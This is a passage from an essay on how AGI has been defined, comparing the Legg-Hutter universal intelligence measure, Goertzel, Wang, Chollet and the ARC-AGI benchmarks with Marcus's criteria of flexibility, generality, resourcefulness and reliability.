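The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, but then 58. The data don't rule out 58, but 10 is the correct answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that prefer simple explanations to do better on average, so they gave simple environments more weight.

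They deliberately weighted environments by complexity rather than difficulty. An extremely complex environment would be easy if it gave the maximum reward whatever the agent did.

### A specialist against a generalist

The example below shows how the sum treats breadth. The specialist is perfect in environment A and useless elsewhere, while the generalist earns 0.6 everywhere.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
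|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 0.125 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.6 |

If only A and B exist, the specialist scores 0.125. The generalist scores 0.6 × (0.125 + 0.03125), or about 0.094, and loses, although it copes with twice as many environments. If C and D are included, the specialist still scores 0.125, but the generalist scores about 0.169 and wins.

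The formula has no separate term for breadth, so the generalist wins only because C and D add enough weight. If C and D each had a complexity of ten bits, the generalist would score only about 0.095 and lose, even though it copes with four environments and its rival with only one.

Legg and Hutter nevertheless expected specialists to score badly. They reckoned that Deep Blue has a very low score, because the formula gives little weight to an environment as complex as chess and the machine can do nothing else. They ranked it below a very crude learner, which keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and usually repeats the action with the best results. A longer memory raises that learner's score, as does planning two steps ahead. These rankings are sensible and support the claim that the formula measures something like general intelligence.

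An environment that takes 20 bits to describe has a weight of about a millionth, and a program that described a hospital or a law firm would be vastly longer than that. Nearly all of an agent's score must therefore come from tiny abstract games. Because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, but they left the question to experiment. The measure is awkward for anyone who wants to define AGI, because a machine might outscore people on it and still be unable to do any job that people do.

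### Can anyone calculate the score?

Nobody can compute K exactly. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that produces a given result, you would have to know what every shorter program does, including whether it ever finishes. Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program finishes.

Legg and Hutter conceded the point but replied that a definition need not be a test. They compared intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though nobody can check for every regularity. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them. This is a good reply, and it applies equally to fixed benchmarks of intelligence.

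In practice, the score still has to be approximated. Legg and Hutter suggested generating environment programs at random, running the agent in each and weighting each result by the length of the program. They also suggested replacing K with a measure that counts running time as well as length, which a computer can calculate. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to turn the definition into a practical test.

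An older test had already shown that complexity measures can work in practice. The C-Test, by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, consists of letter puzzles, each with a calculated complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (next letter d) has 14. People have taken the test and the results were plausible. Legg and Hutter's main criticism was that the test-taker only has to observe, whereas the agents in their own definition have to act.

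### The choice of reference machine

The other, more damaging technical objection is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in or, in the theory, on the universal Turing machine that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Changing the machine alters K by at most a constant number of bits, because any universal machine can imitate any other with a fixed translation program. That constant hardly matters for many purposes, but here a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

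Suppose environment A takes 1 bit instead of 3 on another machine, and the others stay as they were. The specialist's score rises to 0.5 and the generalist's to about 0.39, so the specialist now scores higher across the four environments, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Hutter was now criticizing a definition he had helped to write. The proofs concern AIXI, a hypothetical agent that Hutter had designed. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but in theory it gets the highest possible score if the examiner uses the same reference machine as AIXI.

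With a different reference machine, AIXI can get almost the lowest score. Leike and Hutter imagine an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to “hell”, a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to “heaven”, a reward of 1 forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment, say, 99.9% of the weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. For any computable agent, including one that does nothing, they can similarly choose a machine that brings its score close to the maximum. They conclude that the Legg-Hutter score is “entirely subjective”.

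A defender can reply that nobody would choose such a machine. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as people used simple machines. It is hard, though, to say which machines are simple. The physicist Markus Müller tried to identify them through a random process in which universal machines imitate one another, with shorter translations more likely. He hoped the process would settle on some machines as natural choices, but he found that it never settles.

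One could also demand short translations to and from some agreed machine, but somebody would have to choose that machine. The demand also wouldn't exclude every bad case. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that makes AIXI follow any given policy for as long as that policy's expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum, and this machine needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

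*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weights for a different reason. It accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for this particular formula. Without the razor, the weights would be unjustified even if everyone agreed on a machine. The formula is exact only after someone has chosen a machine, and that choice can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

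### Breadth apart from ability

In the 2011 blog post about the term AGI, Goertzel mentions his paper for the 2010 AGI conference, which formally distinguishes the generality of an intelligence from its degree, two things that the weighted total combines.

The paper divides an agent's success in each context by the agent's total success and measures breadth as the entropy of the resulting shares. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, is highest when a total is spread evenly. In the example with four environments, the specialist earns all its reward in A, so its breadth is 0 bits. The generalist earns a quarter of its reward in each, so its breadth is 2 bits, the maximum for four environments.

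An agent that earned 0.01 in every environment would also have a breadth of 2 bits. It would be as general as the generalist but almost useless. A system that solves some hard problems brilliantly and fails at the rest can have a high degree of intelligence with little breadth. So neither breadth nor the total can define AGI by itself. Anyone who used both would have to decide how much of each is enough.

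Entropy also doesn't account for how similar the environments are, so an agent that played a hundred slight variants of chess equally well would count as very broad. Correcting this would require a measure of how much tasks differ, which is almost as hard to find as a definition of generality.

Goertzel's 2010 paper also changed the weights, replacing program length with the probability of each environment and goal in the setting that matters to the assessor. This addresses the problem of the tiny abstract games, because a hospital can now count for more than a coin-guessing game. However, a system now has a separate score for each setting, so people who disagree about which setting matters will also disagree about the score.

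### Wang: too little knowledge and too little time

Wang defines intelligence without using a number. In the wording that Legg and Hutter collected, it is the ability of an information processing system “to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources”. Wang means that the system has limited capacity, has to work in real time, and may at any moment meet data or tasks that nobody foresaw. On this view, a program that sorts a list of names needs no intelligence, because it has a method that is certain to succeed and enough time to carry it out.

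Wang's wording mentions a single environment and says nothing about a wide range of them. Generality enters only through the tasks that nobody foresaw.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter objected that the clause about resources is either superfluous or wrong. If every real system has limited resources, there is no need to say so. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than the person.

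The rat is a better objection to definitions based on efficiency than to Wang's. His clause describes the conditions under which a system has to work, not its performance divided by brain size, and even the most powerful computer imaginable would lack knowledge of tomorrow's tasks. The real disagreement is about AIXI, which Legg and Hutter consider the most intelligent agent possible. By Wang's standard it is not intelligent at all, because it assumes unlimited computation and so never has to decide what to leave out. Wang's condition is more useful for building a machine, since it identifies the problem that every real machine has, while Legg and Hutter's definition is better for comparing machines because it yields a ranking.

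In 2020 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a set of commentaries on Wang's definition. In one of them Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, recommended McCarthy's definition, “the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world”. Wang's does not mention goals, and without them it is hard to say whether a system has adapted well or merely changed.

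### Chollet: skill divided by its price

Legg and Hutter did not care how an agent acquired its abilities. They said that even if a machine looked up every answer in an impossibly large table, its inner workings would not matter as long as it succeeded across a huge range of environments. Chollet (2019) took the opposite view in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge, developers can give a system any level of skill at a task, so that skill is little evidence of the system's own ability to generalise.

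Chollet argued that people easily mistake a machine's skill for intelligence because skill is good evidence of intelligence in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that would also help with other tasks. A chess program's skill may instead come from the intelligence of its programmers. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, had complained that critics stop calling something thinking as soon as a computer can do it. Chollet answered that skill at one task never demonstrated intelligence in a machine, unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

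Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out some further weights and averages, the formula for a single task is:

intelligence = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that training does not provide. Priors are the part of the solution the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. The full measure averages over all tasks in a chosen scope.

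Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first had priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2. The second had priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.7, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 1.2, or 0.5. They would score equally on a test of skill, but by Chollet's measure the first is four times as intelligent. The giant look-up table would score very low, because all its skill comes from priors.

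This expresses mathematically the point about preparation that separates flexibility from breadth. But Chollet measures all three quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute this score exactly either. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole “sprawling intuitive notion” reduces to it. A scientist who has spent forty years becoming wise about one subject is intelligent in an ordinary sense that the ratio does not capture.

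### The ARC-AGI tests

In the same paper, Chollet also proposed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need almost no knowledge beyond what people have innately or pick up as small children, such as the ideas of objects, numbers and symmetry. Since nobody can measure a system's priors, Chollet tried to choose tasks for which most priors would be useless.

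The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire “*any* skill a human can, as *efficiently* as a human can”. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the series measures the “residual gap” between current systems and that standard. On this reading, failing a test shows that a gap remains, but a system could pass and still fall short of the standard.

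Systems that used large amounts of computing power beat the first version, and ARC-AGI-2 followed with harder puzzles. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24.03% of its private set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, reached 91.25%, a result the foundation announced on 4 December 2026. Three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Their programs ran offline, so they could not use the largest commercial models.

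ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan its moves. People can solve all of the games. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that passes it the game and stores its notes. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. A provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

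OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) drew attention to the difference in July. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six when it could keep its reasoning. The results from ARC Prize and Faisal since September show the same effect.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
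|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard figures are better for comparing companies, because every model works under the same conditions. The adapter figures are probably better evidence of what the systems can do. A person playing one of these games remembers the reasoning behind their last move, and few people would consider a test fair if it took that memory away.

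Chollet's definition measures efficiency, and the recent results are strong on that measure too. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize describes how the model turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. Under the standard harness, the whole test cost about $48,000 at medium reasoning effort and $26,000 at maximum effort, because the model needed fewer moves when it reasoned harder.

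Actions and dollars are only stand-ins for Chollet's ratio, though. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems of similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Neither comparison counts what a model learned before the test began. Chollet's formula includes all of that in the priors, which are immense for a large language model. A small model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. It may compare better with the leaders by Chollet's definition than by score, but nobody has the figures needed to calculate this.

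*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different worry, that a benchmark made of one kind of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that puzzle and not general intelligence. The ARC-AGI competition gives this some support. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards without training on the test games. Its agents tested hypotheses with short bursts of moves and recorded confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files, so in that sense it learned each game as it played. But Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices, and some submissions used weights that were trained further for the contest, so human engineers did part of the adapting.

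The worry is weaker for the general-purpose models. ARC-AGI-3 differs a good deal from the earlier grids because it requires exploring and choosing a goal, and within six months of its launch a commercial model had almost perfect results with an adapter. This is real evidence of flexibility in small, self-contained worlds, but much weaker evidence that a model can acquire “any skill a human can”, which includes skills that take years and depend on other people. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not only applying known ones.

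### The objection that general intelligence does not exist

Gopnik and Pinker would reject all four definitions because they deny that general intelligence exists, though Pinker accepts it as a statistic about test scores. If they mean that no single ingredient makes a mind intelligent, their objection doesn't rule out the definitions, since none of them names an ingredient. Legg and Hutter, for example, treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities let an agent succeed, including some that people may not have.

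Gopnik also holds that different problems call for different abilities, so no one kind of intelligence can do everything. The "no free lunch" theorem seems to support this. Every method of solving problems does equally well when its results are averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, because its successes on some problems are offset by failures on others. The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem does not apply to their measure, which weights problems unequally. Most of the problems in the theorem have no learnable pattern, and an agent loses little by being bad at those.

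In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that human beings seem general to themselves only because they can't conceive of most of the problems they can't solve. Hassabis replied in public that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goertzel had accepted in 2011 that no real system is totally general, but added that some systems can still be more general than others.

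Treating generality as a matter of degree answers the objection as long as people can say what makes one system more general than another. This would be easiest if one system did at least as well as the other in every environment and better in at least one, since it would then rank higher under any weights. But Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens across all computable environments. At the point where two agents first act differently, one can construct an environment that rewards one agent's choice forever and gives the other nothing. Even a chess program is therefore better than a human being in some environment other than chess.

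If we exclude environments that do nothing but penalize human beings for not being Deep Blue, we can compare generality again. A program that plays chess and checkers is more general than one that plays chess equally well but nothing else, and a person who can also cook, argue and find the way home is more general than either. The order depends on which environments we keep. For AGI, most people have kept the ones that human beings deal with, which gives "general" a usable meaning but makes it relative to human life.

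## Resourcefulness and reliability: what Marcus's 2022 definition added

Marcus's definition added “resourcefulness” and “reliability”. A system without them might handle most of what human beings deal with and still be a poor substitute for a person, because it stops when a tool is missing or invents an answer when it doesn't know. The other two criteria, flexibility and generality, were already familiar. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind discussions of AGI, finds that people who favour the term widely agree that generality is important, and it quotes Goertzel's emphasis in 2014 on “generality, adaptability and flexibility”.

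### A tweet, a forecast and a bet

Marcus posted the definition on Twitter on 25 May 2022, according to the AI blog Zbigatron (2023), so he did not write it for his bet with Musk. Five days later, Musk tweeted to Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that 2029 was a pivotal year and added, “I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then”. The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) called this possibly Musk's most ridiculous prediction yet. Marcus published the open letter on 31 May.

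In the tweet, Marcus used AGI as shorthand for “any intelligence (there might be many)” with the four qualities. He cut the words in brackets when he quoted the tweet in the letter. Those words leave room for minds built quite differently from ours. On that reading, the comparison with human intelligence concerns how well a machine copes and does not restrict how it works.

Marcus told Musk that the term AGI was “pretty vague”, which was “not good for either of us”, so he added five practical tests for the bet and offered to stake $100,000. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the offer, and other supporters soon raised the total to $500,000, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). A week after the letter, Musk had not replied.

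Legg's approval is the best documented. Marcus recorded it in a note to the letter, and Legg and seven co-authors later discussed the definition in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023). They credit Marcus with capturing both generality and performance. They take "reliability" to express performance and "flexible" to imply that a system can learn new skills, but they do not comment on resourcefulness.

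The evidence for the other endorsements is thinner. In a later post, *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus reports that Goertzel and Legg both "signed off at the time" and that Voss was also fine with the definition. Voss's endorsement rests on Marcus's word. Goertzel tweeted that the five tests would signify real progress, but this praises the tests, not the definition. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), he describes general intelligence in terms of achieving varied goals in varied contexts and handling situations quite different from those a system's creators anticipated. That matches "flexible and general" but has no counterpart to resourcefulness or reliability.

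In the later post, Marcus also misdates the definition to May 2023, a year too late, and says he based it on conversations with Goertzel and Legg. In 2023 he had said that he offered his own definition and then asked Legg about it. He also writes in the later post that the definition of AGI has been “reasonably clear” for a long time, which is hard to reconcile with “pretty vague”. These discrepancies don't make the definition any worse. But Legg could accept it in 2022 without having meant it in 2002, so his approval is weak evidence about the term's original meaning.

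### Where the two words came from

Marcus took reliability from his own earlier work. In 2019 he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published *Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*. In its description of the book, the publisher contrasts the closed, fixed-rule systems where AI had succeeded with the open-ended real world, and looks forward to AI that people can trust in their homes, cars and doctors' offices. Trujillo (2023), in *A Phenomenological Reply to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's Rebooting AI*, summarises the book as an account of what machines must reproduce from human intelligence to become general. Marcus had therefore connected generality with trust three years before the tweet.

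Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, named the goal "robust artificial intelligence". People can depend on a robust system to use its knowledge consistently across many kinds of problem. It combines knowledge from several sources, reasons flexibly and transfers what it learns from one context to another, as one would expect of an ordinary adult. Of the main elements of the 2022 definition, this description includes breadth, flexibility, reliability and the comparison with people, and lacks only resourcefulness.

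In 2020, however, Marcus distinguished robust AI from AGI. He called robustness “a modest goal”, less ambitious than AGI and a step towards it. Two years later he used nearly the same list to define AGI, and by 2026 Marcus and two co-authors were arguing that AGI had meant robust, flexible competence from the beginning. In 2023, when he accused Legg of lowering the standard, he wrote, “Whose goal post changed? Not mine.” That is true of the years after 2022, but between 2020 and 2022 he seems to have moved robustness from a stage on the way to AGI into the definition. He could reply that his 2022 definition still requires more than robustness, because it includes resourcefulness and the words “or beyond”.

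The closest the 2020 paper comes to resourcefulness is its example of the Apollo 13 mission in 1970. The astronauts were running out of breathable air, and engineers had to work out how to fix a filter problem with what was on board. Marcus called the fix “a kind of one-off solution”. He doubted that a system could find one if it had learned only by trial and error, without built-in knowledge.

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, had already treated resourcefulness as a subject of research. In *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase* (1998), he said the first priority should be to understand “what makes human thought so resourceful”. He devoted a chapter to resourcefulness in *The Emotion Machine* (2006), which Wang's online introduction lists among the influential books of the period when interest in general-purpose AI revived. Marcus uses the word in a very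 similar way, but he doesn't mention Minsky in the letter or in the later posts that defend the definition, and the similarity alone doesn't establish that Minsky influenced him.

### A kitchen without a rolling pin

Resourcefulness is the ability to find another way when the usual method fails or the means are lacking. Minsky observed that an animal with only one way to do something will die in the wrong environment, whereas people “rarely get totally stuck”. In *Resourcefulness*, a draft chapter, Minsky (2005) read Descartes's argument about reason as a universal instrument as being about this quality. Earlier machines had only one way to do each task, and programmers continued the habit. Minsky complained in another draft chapter, *Part VI. Common Sense*, that they usually gave a program only the knowledge they thought it would need for each problem.

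In Minsky's account, the alternatives come from representing the same thing in several ways. A person can think of an old-fashioned telephone as a dumbbell-shaped object, a device with one end for talking and another for listening, or a way to reach someone far away. If one description doesn't help, another may. Minsky suspected that the brain links these descriptions, an arrangement he called a “panalogy”, so that a person can switch between them without starting again.

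Suppose a cook has to bake a pie in an unfamiliar kitchen and finds no rolling pin. The cook could roll out the dough with a wine bottle, but only after recognizing that it is a smooth, heavy cylinder as well as a container for wine.

A wide repertoire would help in a different way. A cook who knows 500 recipes can make soup instead, which may be sensible but doesn't produce the pie. One successful pie doesn't prove that the cook improvised, because some cooks have learned a list of substitutes for the rolling pin that includes wine bottles. The examiner would have to take away the bottles, the straight-sided glasses and everything else on the usual list. If the cook then presses the dough between two baking trays, that shows an understanding that the rolling pin was there to apply pressure and make the dough thin and even. Knowing another thousand recipes would not show this, since a person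 can follow every one without asking why it requires a particular tool.

Improvising also requires noticing failure. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Minsky said that any one method, however good, gets stuck on some problems, so parts of the mind have to know when they are doing badly. The cook has to notice the dough tearing and remember what caused it, to avoid doing the same thing again and to work out what to change. Minsky thought in 1998 that some programs already kept better records of their own activity than people do, but had no good way of using them. An examiner can therefore look at the failed attempts as well as the pie. If the attempts differ from one another, that suggests the cook is searching for a solution rather than stuck.

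Resourcefulness is arguably one form of flexibility, since a missing tool is a new condition. It still deserves its own word because it means finding another way to reach the same goal, while a flexible system can also adapt by changing its goal, like the cook who makes soup.

Minsky's examples mostly involve switching between methods that a person already has, while the Apollo 13 engineers had to invent one. The word "resourcefulness" covers both. A large enough store of methods, with a good way of choosing among them, would provide the first kind but not the second, which is also much rarer in people.

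### The calculator and the duty to decline

In 2023 Marcus argued that beating typical people was too low a standard for AGI. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, but he pointed out that nobody would buy a calculator just because it did this better than the average person, or even the best one. We expect a calculator to be right every time. He thought that no AGI “worth its salt” would fail at such arithmetic, and that it should also decline to do what it can't do and “have the wisdom to know the difference”.

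This is stricter than his definition. Reliability “comparable to” a person's would allow a machine as many mistakes in long multiplication as a careful bookkeeper makes, while the calculator standard allows none. The two standards are easier to reconcile if an AGI may use tools. Bookkeepers use calculators because they know their mental arithmetic is unreliable, and a machine could do the same. The human comparison would then apply to its judgement about when to use a calculator.

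A high average score does not establish reliability either. Suppose 99% of the situations a system meets are ordinary and it handles 99.9% of them correctly, but it gets only half of the unusual ones right. In 10,000 situations, it makes about 10 mistakes in the ordinary cases and 50 in the unusual ones. Its overall score is 99.4%, even though it fails half the time in unusual situations. Marcus warned Musk about this problem. Developers have plenty of data about common situations and very little about rare ones. A few weeks before the letter, a Tesla driving itself to its owner had crashed into a $3 million jet parked at a mostly empty airport.

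In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus calls intelligence “pointillistic” when it works in many cases but fails unpredictably in others that look much the same. One image classifier could recognise school buses, but not one lying on its side on a snowy road. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was given a story to continue in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. It produced the right kind of answer, a number, but put the total at seventeen instead of seven.

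A much simpler neural network shows how a system can fail like this. It was trained to return the binary number it was given, but its training examples were all even numbers, which end in 0. It typically returned new even numbers, such as 1110, correctly, but when given 1111 it typically returned 1110, because the last digit had always been 0 in training. Tests using only even numbers would have missed this failure.

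Many such errors disappear in later models. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Scott Alexander pointed out that later GPT models had corrected most of the mistakes on Marcus's own lists. Marcus agreed that later models were more likely to answer any given example correctly, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. Which of them is right depends on whether the systems improve on unusual questions as well as familiar ones, since that would make them more reliable in Marcus's sense. Better scores on even numbers, for example, would not have shown whether the network could handle odd ones.

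A system that declines some questions can be more useful than one that answers more of them correctly. Suppose one system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, with no sign of which answers are wrong. Another answers 80 correctly and declines the other 20. Users of the first have to check all 100 answers. If users of the second have learned from experience to trust it, they only have to find 20 answers elsewhere. A system that declined everything would never be wrong but would be useless, so a reliable system must also answer a reasonable share of questions. MYCIN's "unrecognized response" to new bacteria was a crude example of declining.

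A very reliable system may still be untrustworthy. In a 2020 footnote, Marcus called reliability one of many prerequisites for trustworthiness, along with values and good engineering practice. A resourceful system may also be untrustworthy, just as a cook who needs a rolling pin may take the neighbour's without asking.

### How the criteria come apart

A calculator has superhuman abilities in arithmetic, as *AGI Progress Report* observes, but it is nowhere near general intelligence. Morris and colleagues do not class calculator software as AI at all. Other cases, most of them hypothetical, meet different combinations of the four criteria.

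| Case | General | Flexible | Resourceful | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pocket calculator | No | No | No | Yes, at arithmetic |
| A thousand specialist programs behind a simple switchboard | Broad, over the listed tasks | No | No | Yes, on the listed tasks |
| A robot that can mend any tractor with wire and scrap, but do nothing else | No | Only with tractors | Yes, with tractors | Yes, with tractors |
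| A robot cook that will attempt any dish with any equipment and ruins half of them | Broad, within cooking | Yes, within cooking | Yes | No |
| A robot cook that knows 500 recipes and declines whenever a tool is missing | Broad, within cooking | No | No | Yes |

The last two cases show that resourcefulness and reliability can conflict. Improvising is risky, but a machine that declines whenever its usual method is unavailable never improvises. Marcus's phrase about knowing the difference implies that a system should judge when to improvise and when to decline. A ruined pie does little harm, so the cook may as well try the baking trays, but a pharmacist who has run out of a drug should be much slower to improvise.

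In other circumstances, resourcefulness produces reliability. Minsky's example was judging distance, which people do using an object's apparent size, the difference between the images in their two eyes, haze, texture, which objects overlap, and memory. Every method fails sometimes. Someone who mistakes a toy car for a real one will misjudge its distance, the eye's focus helps only with nearby things, and some people can't compare the images from their two eyes. Yet people make hundreds of these judgements and rarely fall down the stairs.

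If three methods each fail one time in ten, independently, all three fail only one time in a thousand. Someone who can tell which methods have failed almost always has a working one left. Someone who can't tell, and goes with the majority, may be wrong whenever at least two fail, which happens 2.8% of the time. That is better than the 10% of a single method, but 28 times the 0.1% error rate with self-monitoring. The advantage shrinks if the same conditions make several methods fail at once, as darkness does with most of the visual ones.

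### Is reliability part of intelligence?

People are unreliable too. They forget appointments, misremember conversations and get sums wrong, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A 2026 essay arguing that AGI has arrived, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, makes the related point that “we credit individual people with general intelligence on the basis of much weaker evidence” than current language models provide.

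This is a good objection to the calculator standard, which no human mind meets, but it is less effective against the definition, which requires only reliability comparable to a person's. The kind of mistake also matters. People's errors are often predictable. People do worse when they are tired, and most adults know they can't multiply seven-digit numbers in their heads. Someone who can track frogs on a log in one story can generally do it in the next, so we can infer a good deal about a person's abilities from a small sample. We can't do this with a pointillistic system, which is a reason to demand more evidence from a machine. The reply has limits, because people can also be confidently wrong, and a machine whose failures became as rare and as predictable as a person's would meet the criterion.

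A more fundamental objection is that reliability is an engineering property, separate from intelligence. An intelligent computer with a faulty power supply would be unreliable but still intelligent, and a calculator is reliable without having general intelligence. Wang and Goertzel's 2012 description of general intelligence also suggests that the two are separate, since it did not require solutions to be absolutely correct.

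Some unreliability, as in the power supply example, has nothing to do with intelligence. But the errors of the network that handled only even numbers revealed that it had never learned the general rule, although its correct answers had suggested that it had. A definition of AGI has good reason to count failures of this kind, because they are evidence about what a system understands.

Morris and colleagues give another reason for including reliability. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGI because they could do so many kinds of things. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but is not reliably correct, is not yet general at a sufficient level of performance. Suppose a system succeeds at least half the time on 100 tasks, but at least 99% of the time on only 20 of them. Its breadth is 100 tasks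 or 20, depending on the success rate required. Anyone who states how general a system is has therefore chosen a standard of reliability, even if they don't mention it.

Knowing when to decline is also closer to intelligence than to engineering. Morris and colleagues treat being able to learn new tasks and to recognise when one needs clarification or help as prerequisites for generality. This seems right, because a system that meets unfamiliar problems won't always be able to handle them, and it can't look for another method unless it notices this.

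Marcus had good reason to include reliability, but the calculator is a poor example of it. Perfect performance at a fixed task has much less to do with general intelligence than consistency in unfamiliar cases and awareness of one's own limits do.

### Can anyone apply the criteria?

Resourcefulness has no accepted measure. The nearest candidate may be the test of "on-the-spot reasoning" in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-authored. On-the-spot reasoning means solving new problems without relying exclusively on learned patterns, and examiners test it through deduction and induction. Such problems overlap with the cook's, but a logic puzzle normally supplies everything the solver needs. The cook also has to notice that something is missing, search the kitchen, and find out whether the substitute works.

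Resourcefulness can be observed even without a measure for it. An examiner can let a system start work, remove a tool it depends on, and record whether it reaches the original goal and how often it repeats a failed attempt. Scoring is harder, because somebody must decide how good a pie made with baking trays has to be. The test would also lose its value once builders knew which tools would be removed, since they could then teach the system to use the substitutes. Legg and Hutter's reply about randomness, that a definition can be sound even though no fixed test captures it, applies here too. But it is less persuasive in this case because they had an exact definition, whereas Marcus names resourcefulness without defining it.

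The remaining complaint is that the whole sentence is too vague to settle any disputed case. Marcus partly conceded this by adding the five tests. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes his sentence in a table of competing definitions and also notes his call to make it operational. The tests make a bet possible, but they don't remove the vagueness. Morris and colleagues accept that failing some of them may indicate that a system is not an AGI, but doubt that passing them would be enough to show that it is. Marcus also had to clarify the rules in June 2024, adding that one system had to pass at least three tests, since three separate systems would not count as general.

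Even without a precise threshold, Marcus's definition clearly rules out a calculator and the switchboard. Critics can also use it to examine a system that scores well on benchmarks, by checking what happens when its usual method fails and whether it detects its own errors. Disputes arise over systems that do fairly well on all four criteria, where the answer depends heavily on how one reads the phrase “comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence”.

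*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to this kind of comparison because people differ so much in ability, education and access to tools that "human" names no fixed standard. In the kitchen, for example, two referees could agree about everything a machine did and still disagree about whether its resourcefulness was comparable to a person's, because one was thinking of a professional chef and the other of a student who rarely cooks.

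## Comparable to human intelligence: which humans, and at which tasks

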